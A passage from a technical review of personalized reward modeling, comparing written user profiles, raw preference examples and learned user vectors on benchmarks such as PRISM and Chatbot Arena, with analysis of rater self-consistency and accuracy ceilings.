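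If all five models prefer the same response, it is probably much better by shared standards, as in the accuracy pair above. Dropping such pairs leaves a larger share that resemble the length pair, where taste can decide the choice. The filter can also remove a prompt about a matter of taste when one answer is clearly better. One discarded prompt was "Name films like the video game Factorio". People's tastes in films differ, but they will hardly affect the choice if one chatbot names five suitable films and the other misunderstands the question.

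Ryan and colleagues also wanted to remove cases where a user had picked a nonsensical answer by mistake or out of mischief. But a unanimous verdict from the judges doesn't distinguish these cases from unusual taste. If someone consistently likes blunt answers that all five models reject, the filter discards the choices that reveal the most about that person.

When two language models disagree about which response is better, it doesn't necessarily mean that two people would. On a difficult factual question, some models may not know which answer is right, even though nearly every user would prefer the right one. Models can also disagree because they are sensitive to the order of the responses, or because they have quirks of their own. *Machine individuality*, a 2026 paper on ten language models' ratings of words, attributes only 32% of the variation in the ratings to judgments that the models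 share. Much of the rest reflects how particular models rate particular words. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.48 to 0.67 on average.

The reward models' accuracy is the best evidence that many of the contested pairs aren't decided by taste. Suppose a share f of the pairs depends entirely on taste or chance, so a model without user information gets half of them right, and that it gets all the other pairs right. Its accuracy is then 1 − f/2, so 70% accuracy on Chatbot Arena gives f = 60%, and 64% on PRISM gives f = 72%. These are upper limits, since no reward model is perfect on the remaining pairs. At least 40% of the contested Arena pairs must then contain a shared preference that the reward model could learn, even though the five judges disagreed about them.

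The filter makes the benchmark more suitable for studying personalization than a random sample of votes. But a method can improve its score by judging shared quality better, as the results for ordinary reward models show, so a high score doesn't mean it has found anyone's individual taste. General ability also doesn't guarantee success when the user's wishes decide the answer. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where an oracle with the right information is almost always correct, a 7B reward model outscored a 20B model from the same family by 3 to 8 points in all three subject areas.

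### How often do people agree with themselves?

Even a complete description of someone's taste can't predict a choice they would make differently next week. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice to find out how common such choices are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested on a small scale how often raters repeat their own choices. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings, and they preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

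This puts a limit on held-out accuracy. Assume that in every pair there is one response the person tends to prefer, that they pick it with probability p, and that chance affects the two occasions independently. They agree with themselves if they pick this response both times or miss it both times, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.68 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8

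The best possible predictor would always predict the response that the person tends to prefer, and it would be right 80% of the time on these choices. The limit is about 85% for the "much better" pairs and 71% for the "slightly better" ones.

The limit falls if some pairs are more clear-cut than others. In the extreme case, people always make the same choice in 36% of the pairs and flip a coin in the other 64%. They would then agree with themselves 36% + 32% = 68% of the time, just as before. The best possible predictor would be right only 68% of the time, since nothing can predict the coin flips. An agreement rate of 68% therefore means the limit is between 68% and 80%.

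The agreement rate is uncertain because it comes from only 75 repeats. Its 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, which would put the upper limit anywhere from 69% to 88%. The true uncertainty is larger because the repeats come from just ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some disagreements may be changes from a slight preference to none. In a forced choice between two responses, some of these people would have picked the same one again, which would raise both the agreement rate and the upper limit.

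The assumption of independent errors can fail in either direction. If participants remember their first answers and repeat them, their choices look more reliable than they are. Errors can also be similar within one session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state while labeling, rather than lasting traits, systematically distort the labels. For example, a tired rater might favor short responses for an hour. If the rater judged the same pairs again three days later, the changed answers would look like noise. But a model that had read the rater's choices from earlier in that hour could predict the tired answers, and so could exceed the ceiling calculated from the repeat. A profile that recorded this temporary state as a lasting preference for short responses would be wrong by the following week.

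The 80% figure may not apply to PersonalRewardBench, whose users, prompts and pairs are different. If the ceiling there were similar, a reward model with 70% accuracy on Chatbot Arena would be at most ten points below it, and part of that gap would come from the model's failure to learn shared judgments of quality. An accuracy of 70% is better than it sounds, because nobody can reach 100%.

The researchers' own model relies on shared judgment rather than any individual's taste, and it predicted 72.8% of the choices of people who weren't in its training data. It compares two responses on about a dozen features, three of which concern the use of the person's stored facts, and gives each feature the same weight for everybody. The researchers trained it only on the "much better" pairs.

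### Choices with no preference behind them

The calculation above assumes that there is always some response the person tends to prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often untrue. They draw on a long line of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion but didn't want to say so. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so they may answer differently on another day.

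In PRISM, a few participants happened to receive the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's two ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | A chatbot's reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
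| Preference constructed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 9% | A response that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

These are shares of only the inconsistent cases. Those cases came from a larger set of 683 near-identical exchanges, in which 20% of the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Chatbots are most likely to repeat themselves word for word when replying to something like "Hello", so trivial exchanges are probably overrepresented.

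Inconsistent ratings don't always mean inconsistent choices. Someone who gave a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may have been in a harsher mood the first day and scored every response to that prompt lower, without changing their order. The study in which people repeated their choices is more relevant here, even though it was small.

One reply to this argument is that reward models can already handle noise. If someone picks A in 75% of similar situations, the Bradley-Terry formula treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right interpretation, but they object that a noise model treats a weak preference and a missing one as the same kind of thing. Noise can also shift ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a data set where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points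 higher than the less consistent half, a difference that averaging over more raters wouldn't remove.

Meaningless choices distort a written profile more than they distort a reward model. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs can average out a few arbitrary choices, since nothing in the responses consistently predicts them. But a language model asked to explain four choices will give a reason for each, even if one was between two equally good greetings, and the profile may then state that the user appreciates warmth. Ryan and colleagues drop PRISM pairs with close ratings, which removes many near-ties, but the three ratings of "Hello" show that even a large gap can be meaningless.

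### Measuring the parts separately

Psychologists face the same problem when they study how much people agree about beauty. They usually have several people rate the same items twice, some time apart. Differences between items that hold for everybody are shared taste. If one person rates a particular item higher than others do both times, that is private taste, and whatever changes between the two occasions is noise. Private taste and noise can't be separated with only one rating per person and item.

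In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the table shows how the variation in their ratings was divided.

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself (shared taste) | 16% | 45% |
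| This person's view of this item (private taste) | 47% | 26% |
| How high this person rates in general | 13% | 10% |
| Unexplained | 23% | 18% |

When noise and general rating levels are left out, private taste made up 74% of the remaining variation in ratings for art, or 47 / (47 + 16), and 36% for faces. This ratio, called the beholder index, comes from an earlier study by Hönekopp, who found a roughly even split for faces. When the other participants rated the items as they thought people in general would, the index fell only to 68% for art and 27% for faces.

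The role of individual taste also depends on what people are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, which suggests that individual taste had little effect. It seems to have mattered more for dominance, where the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Ratings of chatbot responses probably vary in the same way, with taste mattering less for arithmetic answers than for poems.

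The share of a choice that reflects individual taste depends on which items people judge. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* points out that Hönekopp's estimates for faces differed considerably depending on how varied the faces were. If all the faces are about equally attractive, people have little to agree on, so individual taste accounts for more of the differences in their ratings. Leder and colleagues chose items with a wide range of appeal for this reason. The contested-pair filter does the opposite by removing the pairs with the clearest differences in quality, so any estimate of taste's share from PersonalRewardBench would be too high for ordinary conversations.

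A general tendency to give high or low ratings drops out when people choose between two responses. Raj shows this on PRISM with a model that adds two numbers for each rater to a shared reward:

rating = α_u × r(A) + β_u + noise

The offset β_u is how generous the rater is, and the slope α_u is how strongly their ratings react to a difference in reward. Fitting these numbers, and pulling them toward the average for raters with little data, reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, mostly because of the offsets. Accuracy on pairs stayed at exactly 68.3%. Raj proves that it could not change, because β_u adds the same amount to both responses' predicted ratings and a positive α_u changes the size of the gap between them without reversing it. Raters can therefore use the slider very differently without differing in which response they prefer.

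For preference pairs, a simple version of the psychologists' design would have several people each judge the same pairs twice. The formula that converts self-agreement into an accuracy ceiling could then be applied to agreement between people, giving the ceiling for predictors without user information. If people agreed with themselves 68% of the time and with one another 60% of the time, the ceilings would be 80% with user information and (1 + √0.2) / 2, or 72%, without it. Accounting for individual taste could therefore raise accuracy by up to about eight percentage points, assuming that all pairs were equally clear-cut.

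Most public data sets don't allow this calculation because they rarely contain choices by several users on the same pair, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out. If only one person has judged a pair, their choice of A could mean either that A is better or that it suits their taste. The paper therefore used language models to role-play users in many of its experiments.

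Models such as FaST can partly get around this by assuming that responses share a limited set of features and that users differ only in the weights they give them. The average of all users' weights then represents shared quality, and a user's departures from the average represent taste. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out when a system can learn such a model efficiently from choices. The weights have to vary enough across users to reveal every feature that could change which response is best for somebody. If they do, a simple learning method makes only a limited total amount of error, however long it runs; otherwise, the error keeps growing, though slowly, for any method in a broad class. Kang suggests this may explain why personalized reward models beat ordinary ones in some studies but only match them in others. The proof assumes that each user has a clear favorite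 for every prompt, so it doesn't cover people without a settled preference.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured individual differences in survey answers, using data from 2,058 people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, it found that 61% of the remaining variation was stable and 39% was noise. Of the 61 points that were stable, 6 came from some people's tendency to give higher answers in general. The other 55 came from a particular person's view of a particular question, which is the survey counterpart of individual taste.

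A language model given a long description of each person recovered about a third of the person's general tendency, which would cancel out in a choice between two responses. It recovered only about a tenth of the person's views on particular questions, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model, by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

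Longer descriptions of people improved the model's predictions only slightly. In one data set, the predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average when the model had no description, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with full records from earlier surveys. Training the model on people's answers made its predictions vary as much as real answers do, but they matched individuals less well than before.

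The descriptions worked far better for some questions than for others. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of the variation that came from people's particular views. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's views were about as stable. The records contained some of the information the model missed. A simple regression on the same records, which could also learn from other participants' answers to each question, accounted for 15.4% of the departures in the repeated survey, compared with 5.3% for the language model.

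## Do profiles predict choices better than raw examples or learned vectors?

A written profile can't contain more information about a user than the history behind it. Anyone with the history can write the profile, but nobody can recover the history from the profile. If H is the history, z the profile and Y the user's next choice, then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It implies that the best possible predictor using the history is at least as accurate as the best possible predictor using the profile. The same goes for a user embedding. The model that writes a profile adds general knowledge about people, but none of it is specific to this user, and a predictor that reads the raw examples could have the same knowledge.

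The inequality doesn't apply if the profile draws on anything besides the history, such as the user's own corrections. It also compares perfect predictors, and reward models are far from perfect. Suppose perfect use of the history would give 80% accuracy and perfect use of the profile 75%. A model that achieves 40% of the possible gain over guessing when it reads the long history gets 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62%. If it achieves 90% when it reads the short profile, it gets 50 + 0.9 × 25 = 72.5%.

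When a profile beats raw examples, then, the reward model must be making better use of what it reads. The profile writer may have drawn a conclusion from the examples that the reward model would have missed. A short profile also gives the reward model fewer irrelevant details to memorize during training, and makes the prompt easier to process, with less compute.

### Other ways to represent a user

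Examples of a user's past choices can go into an LLM judge's prompt or into the input of a reward model trained on thousands of such histories. These are quite different tests of raw examples, because the trained model can learn how to use a history and can also overfit to the histories it was trained on.

VPL draws the user embedding z from a probability distribution q that depends on the history. Training maximizes

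E[log σ(r(A|z) − r(B|z))] − β × KL(q(z|H) ‖ N(0, I))

where A is the chosen response. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry term. The second is a penalty for letting q differ from N(0, I), a standard bell curve that is the same for everybody. The penalty disappears if every user gets the standard curve, but z is then random noise, the reward model learns to ignore it, and VPL becomes a shared model, meaning one without user information.

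*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this failure, called posterior collapse, in VPL trained on UltraFeedback-P2 and P4, where the vectors of different kinds of user merged into one cluster. Kim and Kim suggest that long, noisy texts make the vectors hard to learn, and that the reward model can already do well from the prompt and responses alone. A larger language model doesn't prevent collapse. On the much simpler Pets data, VPL collapsed with Llama 3.1 8B but not with Llama 3.2 3B.

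Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) creates an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each of the user's past pairs. It adds a loss of ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)), where μ and μ′ are the centers of the user's and the opposite user's distributions. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, as they do after a collapse.

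Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses a language model to convert each past pair into numbers. A separate small transformer takes these together with the user's choices and predicts the choice on a new pair, without compressing the history into one vector. The language model stays unchanged.

Pluralistic Alignment (PAL) represents each user as a weighted average of K learned vectors, called prototypes, which stand for typical users. A response's score is the dot product of the user's vector and the response's vector. Ryan and colleagues used two prototypes in their tests. Because the weights add up to 1, this reduces each person to a single number between 0 and 1. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead learns several reward functions from all users' data and gives each user a set of weights on them. This resembles FaST, but PReF's functions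 don't have names like "caution" or "precision".

Some methods adjust the reward model itself to the user. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) also combines shared reward functions, and fits each user's weights by further training on that user's history. It learns a starting point for this training, so that a few past choices are enough to fit the weights.

Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT) avoids this extra training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, designed it to write the history directly into some of the model's weights, W. For each past pair, P-TTT takes the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen response (k⁺) and the rejected one (k⁻), and makes the update

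W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size and v is a direction associated with high rewards. In the simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyze, this changes the score of a new response with activations k by c × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)·k, where c is a positive constant and the sum runs over the past pairs. Responses that resemble what the user chose gain points, and those that resemble what the user rejected lose points.

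For example, suppose there is one past pair. New response A has a dot product of 0.8 with the chosen response and 0.3 with the rejected one, so its score rises by 0.5c. For response B, the dot products are 0.2 and 0.6, so its score falls by 0.4c. A's lead over B grows by 0.9c. The model no longer needs the history in its prompt, and training adapts the rest of the model to the altered weights.

### LLM judges and real users

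Ryan and colleagues made the most direct comparison on real choices by giving the same LLM judges a profile, examples, both or neither. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent. For the 8B judge, the profiles come from the instruction they tuned on the 70B model.

| What the judge reads | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
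| Profile | 59.2 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Profile and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

Examples raised the 70B judge's accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, while the profile lowered it by 3.0 and 0.5. Adding the profile to the examples made no difference on Chatbot Arena and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on PRISM.

The reported 95% margins are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena margins are probably too narrow, because the judges were probably given each pair in both orders, and two judgments of the same pair aren't independent. The judges' percentages all fit 568 judgments, twice the number of test pairs. The 70B judge clearly did better with examples than with a profile on PRISM, and likely did on Chatbot Arena too. Most of the other differences on Chatbot Arena could be chance.

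On Chatbot Arena, the 8B judge did better with the profile than with the examples, and best with both, but the four-point difference is no larger than the margin of error. On PRISM, the three kinds of input gave almost the same accuracy. The Chatbot Arena result would fit the idea that a smaller model has more trouble drawing conclusions from old conversations and benefits when the prompt states them. The wording of the profile instruction also mattered. With an instruction tuned on the 8B model, the profile alone gave 57.4% on Chatbot Arena, and both together gave 57.9%. The smallest judge, a 3B model, gained at most 0.6 points from any of these prompts on either data set.

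The best SynthesizeMe prompt included examples in five of six settings, counting one tie. In the sixth, the 3B judge on PRISM, the profile alone scored 0.1 points higher. Ryan and colleagues conclude that examples are crucial, but incorrectly write that the best prompt included them in all six settings.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward examples because SynthesizeMe picks the best of ten sets of examples but writes only one profile. It is therefore evidence that *selected* examples beat an unselected profile.

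A simpler list of untested insights about the user did about as well as the profile. Ryan and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's memory feature by having a language model write one to five insights after each past conversation. With the list, the 70B judge reached 57.6% on Chatbot Arena and 54.2% on PRISM, and the 8B judge reached 58.1% and 54.2%.

In tests with 2 to 15 past pairs, the 70B judge with both a profile and examples gained about 0.8 points of accuracy on Chatbot Arena with each additional pair. It needed about five pairs to beat the same judge without user information, but many Arena users have fewer than that available for writing a profile.

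### Do stronger judges still benefit?

Ryan and colleagues also tested the full SynthesizeMe prompt, with profile and examples, on seven models from other families.

| Judge | Arena, no user information | Arena, SynthesizeMe | PRISM, no user information | PRISM, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 60.7 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2 | 64.7 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
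| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

With both a profile and examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and the average gain across all 14 was about one point. The two losses were on Chatbot Arena with the two Gemini 2.5 models, which were the most accurate there without the profile and examples. These losses amount to about 3 and 10 of the 568 judgments, in single runs, which is too little evidence to conclude that the prompts did harm. On PRISM, the same two models gained 1.7 and 1.3 points. Because the profile and examples were tested together, the profile's contribution can't be determined from these results.

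Nam and colleagues tested PLUS profiles on two larger judges. They used about 300 PRISM conversations of each type.

| PRISM conversations | GPT-4o, no profile | GPT-4o, profile | GPT-4.1, no profile | GPT-4.1, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the user's values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| On controversial subjects | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| From new users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

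GPT-4o gained 6 to 21 points. GPT-4.1 gained about three points on the first two groups and nothing on new users. With so few conversations, the three-point gains could be chance.

Without a profile, GPT-4o did little better than guessing on controversial subjects, while GPT-4.1 got 69% right. The profile may therefore have helped GPT-4o partly by mentioning things that most people want, such as balance and detail. Giving GPT-4o another user's profile would have helped test this. Nam and colleagues also didn't give these judges the raw examples, so their test can't show whether profiles or examples work better.

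### Learned vectors and real users

In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, VPL reached 58.3% accuracy with a 3B model and 58.2% with an 8B model. That is about as accurate as their 70B judge with examples, and more accurate than their smaller judges with any prompt. But VPL, unlike the judges, had trained on other PRISM users' choices, so it could have learned what these raters generally like. An ordinary reward model trained on more of this data, with no user information, did even better.

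GPO reached 55.3 to 56.5% on PRISM and PAL reached 54.2 to 56.8%, depending on model size. On Chatbot Arena, the three methods got between 53.9 and 60.6%, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points, so it's impossible to rank them there.

Nam and colleagues made a more even comparison by training a 0.5B reward model on the same 1,000 PRISM users with each kind of input. They also included a second kind of shared model, Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), which represents disagreement between users by predicting a range of rewards for each response.

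| Input about the user | New conversations, familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary shared model | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| None, DPL | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL vector | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Examples | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Profile, untrained summarizer | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Profile, PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| The user's own survey answers | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS was the most accurate method on new conversations with users whose other conversations were in the training data. It scored 2.8 points above examples and 2.5 above VPL, but only 1.1 above DPL, which has no information about the user. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

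The second column, which covers new users, is the relevant one for a company that wants to personalize its chatbot for newcomers. The two shared models came first and second there. Adding any kind of user information, including participants' own survey answers, reduced accuracy compared with the ordinary shared model. Nam and colleagues think the shared models did well by predicting the majority's choice. A reward model trained on a thousand users can easily learn connections between profiles and choices that hold only for those users.

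GPT-4.1 predicted 74% of new users' choices correctly without a profile, far more than any of these reward models. The test pairs may have differed, but the gap suggests that using a better general judge can improve accuracy much more than adding a description of the user.

### Simulated users and a change of subject

Nam and colleagues found much larger differences on simulated users. These are their results with a 0.5B reward model. The second column shows test results on rabbits and birds after training on cats and dogs.

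| Input about the user | Cats and dogs | Rabbits and birds | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| VPL vector | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Examples | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Profile, untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Profile, PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| True preference | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

The results for rabbits and birds are the best evidence for the written format itself. VPL's vectors worked perfectly for cats and dogs but were no better than guessing for the new animals, because the reward model had been trained only on vectors for cat and dog people. Raw examples generalized partly. A profile that names the user's favorite animal can work for any animal whose name the reward model can process. Even the untrained summarizer's profiles beat the examples, so much of the advantage seems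 to come from putting the preference into words, not from the training. However, the margins of error are wide, at 8 to 10 points, and a favorite animal is easy to infer.

On UltraFeedback-P2, PLUS beat raw examples by almost ten points. It can't have had more information, since the summarizer's input is the same kind of history, but it did use a second model, with 3B parameters, to interpret that history. To check whether model size explained the difference, Nam and colleagues also gave examples to larger reward models, with 7B and 8B parameters. These scored 61.8% and 61.4%, still well below PLUS, so size alone doesn't explain it.

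### The disagreement over PLUS

Wang and colleagues reran PLUS and competing methods in September 2026 and found almost no advantage for PLUS. The table compares their accuracies on UltraFeedback-P2 with those from Nam and colleagues and from the original VPL paper by Poddar and colleagues. Wang's and Nam's groups used the same 0.5B Qwen reward model on this dataset, while Poddar's group used GPT-2.

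| Method | Poddar and colleagues | Nam and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.8 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Examples | – | 59.6 | 53.3 |
| GPO | – | – | 50.5 |
| VPL | 74.8 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| SPL | – | – | 52.7 |
| PLUS | – | 69.4 | 51.8 |
| MRM | – | – | 69.6 |
| P-TTT | – | – | 75.4 |
| True preference | – | 69.1 | – |

PLUS fell from 69.4% to 51.8%, and VPL fell from 74.8% in its own paper to 58.4% and then 50.2%. Each paper's own method scores far higher than its rivals. Wang and colleagues report using the rival methods' original code and tuning them as the papers that introduced them recommend.

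One difference is in the data. If every pair divides the two kinds of user and both kinds are equally common, a shared model can't exceed 50% accuracy. It scored about that in two of the papers but 58% in Nam and colleagues' tests, so their pairs must contain something a shared model can learn. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs where users agree or are undecided. Nam and colleagues mention removing only those where users agree, so they may have kept pairs on which one kind of user had no preference. Their data set is also larger, with about 12,000 training and test examples versus 8,348 in the rerun, though repeated pairs could account for that.

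This can explain why the starting accuracies differ, but not why PLUS's advantage over the shared model fell from 11.3 points in its own paper to 1.9 in the rerun. If the users in the rerun disagree on every pair, knowing which kind of user is choosing should help *more*, as it did for P-TTT, which gained 25 points. On UltraFeedback-P4, the shared model was instead more accurate in the rerun than in the PLUS paper (58.4% against 53.5%), yet PLUS's advantage still shrank, from 8.6 points to 0.5.

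A more likely explanation is that the joint training failed in the rerun. Each of the two models can learn only if the other is already somewhat useful. On UltraFeedback-P2, Nam and colleagues gained 1.8 points using profiles from an untrained summarizer, almost exactly what the whole method gained in the rerun. Unsuitable learning rates could have caused the failure. Nam and colleagues also had more training examples, about 10,000 compared with 7,516 on P2 and 40,000 compared with 15,740 on P4. Their summarizer had 3B parameters, but Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the one they used.

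A fair test would run both versions of PLUS on the same set of pairs and include a reward model that receives the true preference. Wang and colleagues did not test such a model. So far, one group has reported the ten-point lead over examples, and another has failed to reproduce it.

The drop in VPL's accuracy has a similar explanation. In the original experiments, VPL's vectors for the two kinds of user formed separate clusters. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a random half of the choices in each history, accuracy fell to that of the shared model, so VPL had been using the history. In the rerun, its accuracy was 50.2%, which is what a collapse would produce. SPL was designed to prevent collapse, but it reached 52.7% with the Qwen model and 50.6% with a 1B Llama model, so it didn't solve the problem there.

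### Overfitting to raw examples

The rerun shows how raw examples can lead to overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that adding the history raised the reward model's accuracy on the training pairs of UltraFeedback-P2 from 48% to 97%, but the same model got 53% on new pairs.

A single past pair should identify the user if helpfulness users and honesty users choose differently on it. But Wang and colleagues drew each history of four pairs from a pool of 100, which allows 3,921,225 possible sets, so the same history hardly ever appeared twice in the 7,516 training examples. The model could therefore memorize which answer went with each history without learning what distinguishes the two kinds of user. Consistent with this, reversing the choices in the history rarely changed its predictions.

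Good profiles would reduce those millions of histories to two descriptions, one for each kind of user, so the reward model would have much less to memorize. This is the best argument for giving a trained reward model profiles instead of examples, but it depends on the summarizer finding the right distinction. An untrained summarizer usually doesn't find it on this data, and the rerun suggests that training doesn't reliably fix this.

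P-TTT avoids the problem by building the difference between chosen and rejected responses into its update rule. It was also the most accurate method on UltraFeedback-P4 (64.0%, compared with 60.5% for examples) and PersonalLLM (61.3%, compared with 51.1% for examples). Half of the PersonalLLM test pairs came from 20 users who weren't in the training data. PLUS scored 50.7% on PersonalLLM, about the same as guessing, perhaps because no short description fits the dataset's artificial users. Wang and colleagues didn't test any method on real users.

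### Profiles drawn from past questions

*Personalized RewardBench* uses real people's questions and their own accounts of what they wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that covers the asker's wishes and one that avoids them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those wishes and the second kind about 1.5. They also rated the second kind slightly lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9, so a model without user information could use this difference to help identify the preferred answer.

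Current models do fairly well on this benchmark without any user information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 67 to 74% right, depending on the subject area, GPT-5.1 got 65 to 71%, and Gemini 3 Flash got 72 to 76%, though Gemini may have benefited from judging its own writing. Gemini 3 Flash got 98 to 99% when the prompt included the asker's actual wishes. An accurate description raises accuracy by more than 20 points on this benchmark, unlike on PRISM, because the designers built the pairs around it.

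The history consists of earlier questions by the same person, not choices between responses. Adding ten of these questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate than giving them no history. A separately trained model, the planner, then read the history and the new question and wrote down what the person probably wanted. With the planner's text, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a history. Inferred text clearly worked better than raw history here, but the planner was trained on thousands of examples labeled with the correct wishes, which the makers of a preference data set rarely have. It also writes criteria for one question, not a lasting profile.

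Ordinary written profiles had mixed effects. The researchers trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a short persona based on each user's past questions, and tested them in three subject areas. With an 8B base model, the persona raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 2.1 points. With a 3B base model, it raised accuracy in only 5 of 15, and the average change was a loss of 1.3 points. PAL, one of the five kinds, had both the largest gains (3 to 7 points with the 8B model) and the largest losses (5 to 7 points with the 3B model).

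Of these trained models, an ordinary 3B reward model without the persona did best in all three subject areas, with 69 to 71% accuracy. The paper's appendix suggests that this model may have received other information about the user, so the results without the persona may still reflect some personalization.

### When each form wins

When a large LLM judge has a handful of a real user's past choices, selected examples are the best-supported option. Adding a profile to them doesn't clearly help. A profile is more promising for a smaller judge that makes poor use of examples, though the only evidence for this is the 8B model's result on Chatbot Arena.

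Vectors and adjusted weights need a trained reward model, thousands of choices from similar users, and a fixed set of questions that every new user can answer. Poddar and colleagues' GPT-2 tests and the rerun by Wang and colleagues both drew histories from a pool of 100 pairs, much like a questionnaire, which helps a model learn what to infer from each answer. A real user's history contains whatever that person happened to ask about, and on such histories no vector method has clearly beaten a shared model trained on the same people.

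A profile should have the advantage when the subject changes, as it did with rabbits and birds, but only if the preferences it describes still apply. "Prefers cats" doesn't help with a question about tax, and even "prefers short answers" may be wrong there. In the EpiPersona tests, SynthesizeMe's profiles predicted choices much worse on unfamiliar subjects.

Text-based methods can also use histories without rejected responses, which VPL and P-TTT can't do because they need both chosen and rejected responses. Such histories are common, since people normally get one response from a chatbot. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses from the histories in UltraFeedback-P2, the accuracy of PLUS fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%, and that of raw examples fell from 59.6% to 58.6%.

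Speed matters too, because a company may have to score many responses for the same user. In Wang and colleagues' tests, P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as using raw examples and 6 to 10 times as fast as retraining the model on each user's history. Once the summarizer has written a short profile, using it also saves much of the time spent processing raw examples.

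## Does the reward model act on the description it is given?

A profile can raise a reward model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use the preferences it describes. A profile that mentions architecture and charities shows what the person asks about, and a model trained on many users may have learned which answers people with those interests tend to choose. A profile can also change how an LLM judge reasons. If the prompt describes a user who values accuracy and nuance, the judge may compare the two responses more carefully, which would improve its predictions for almost anyone.

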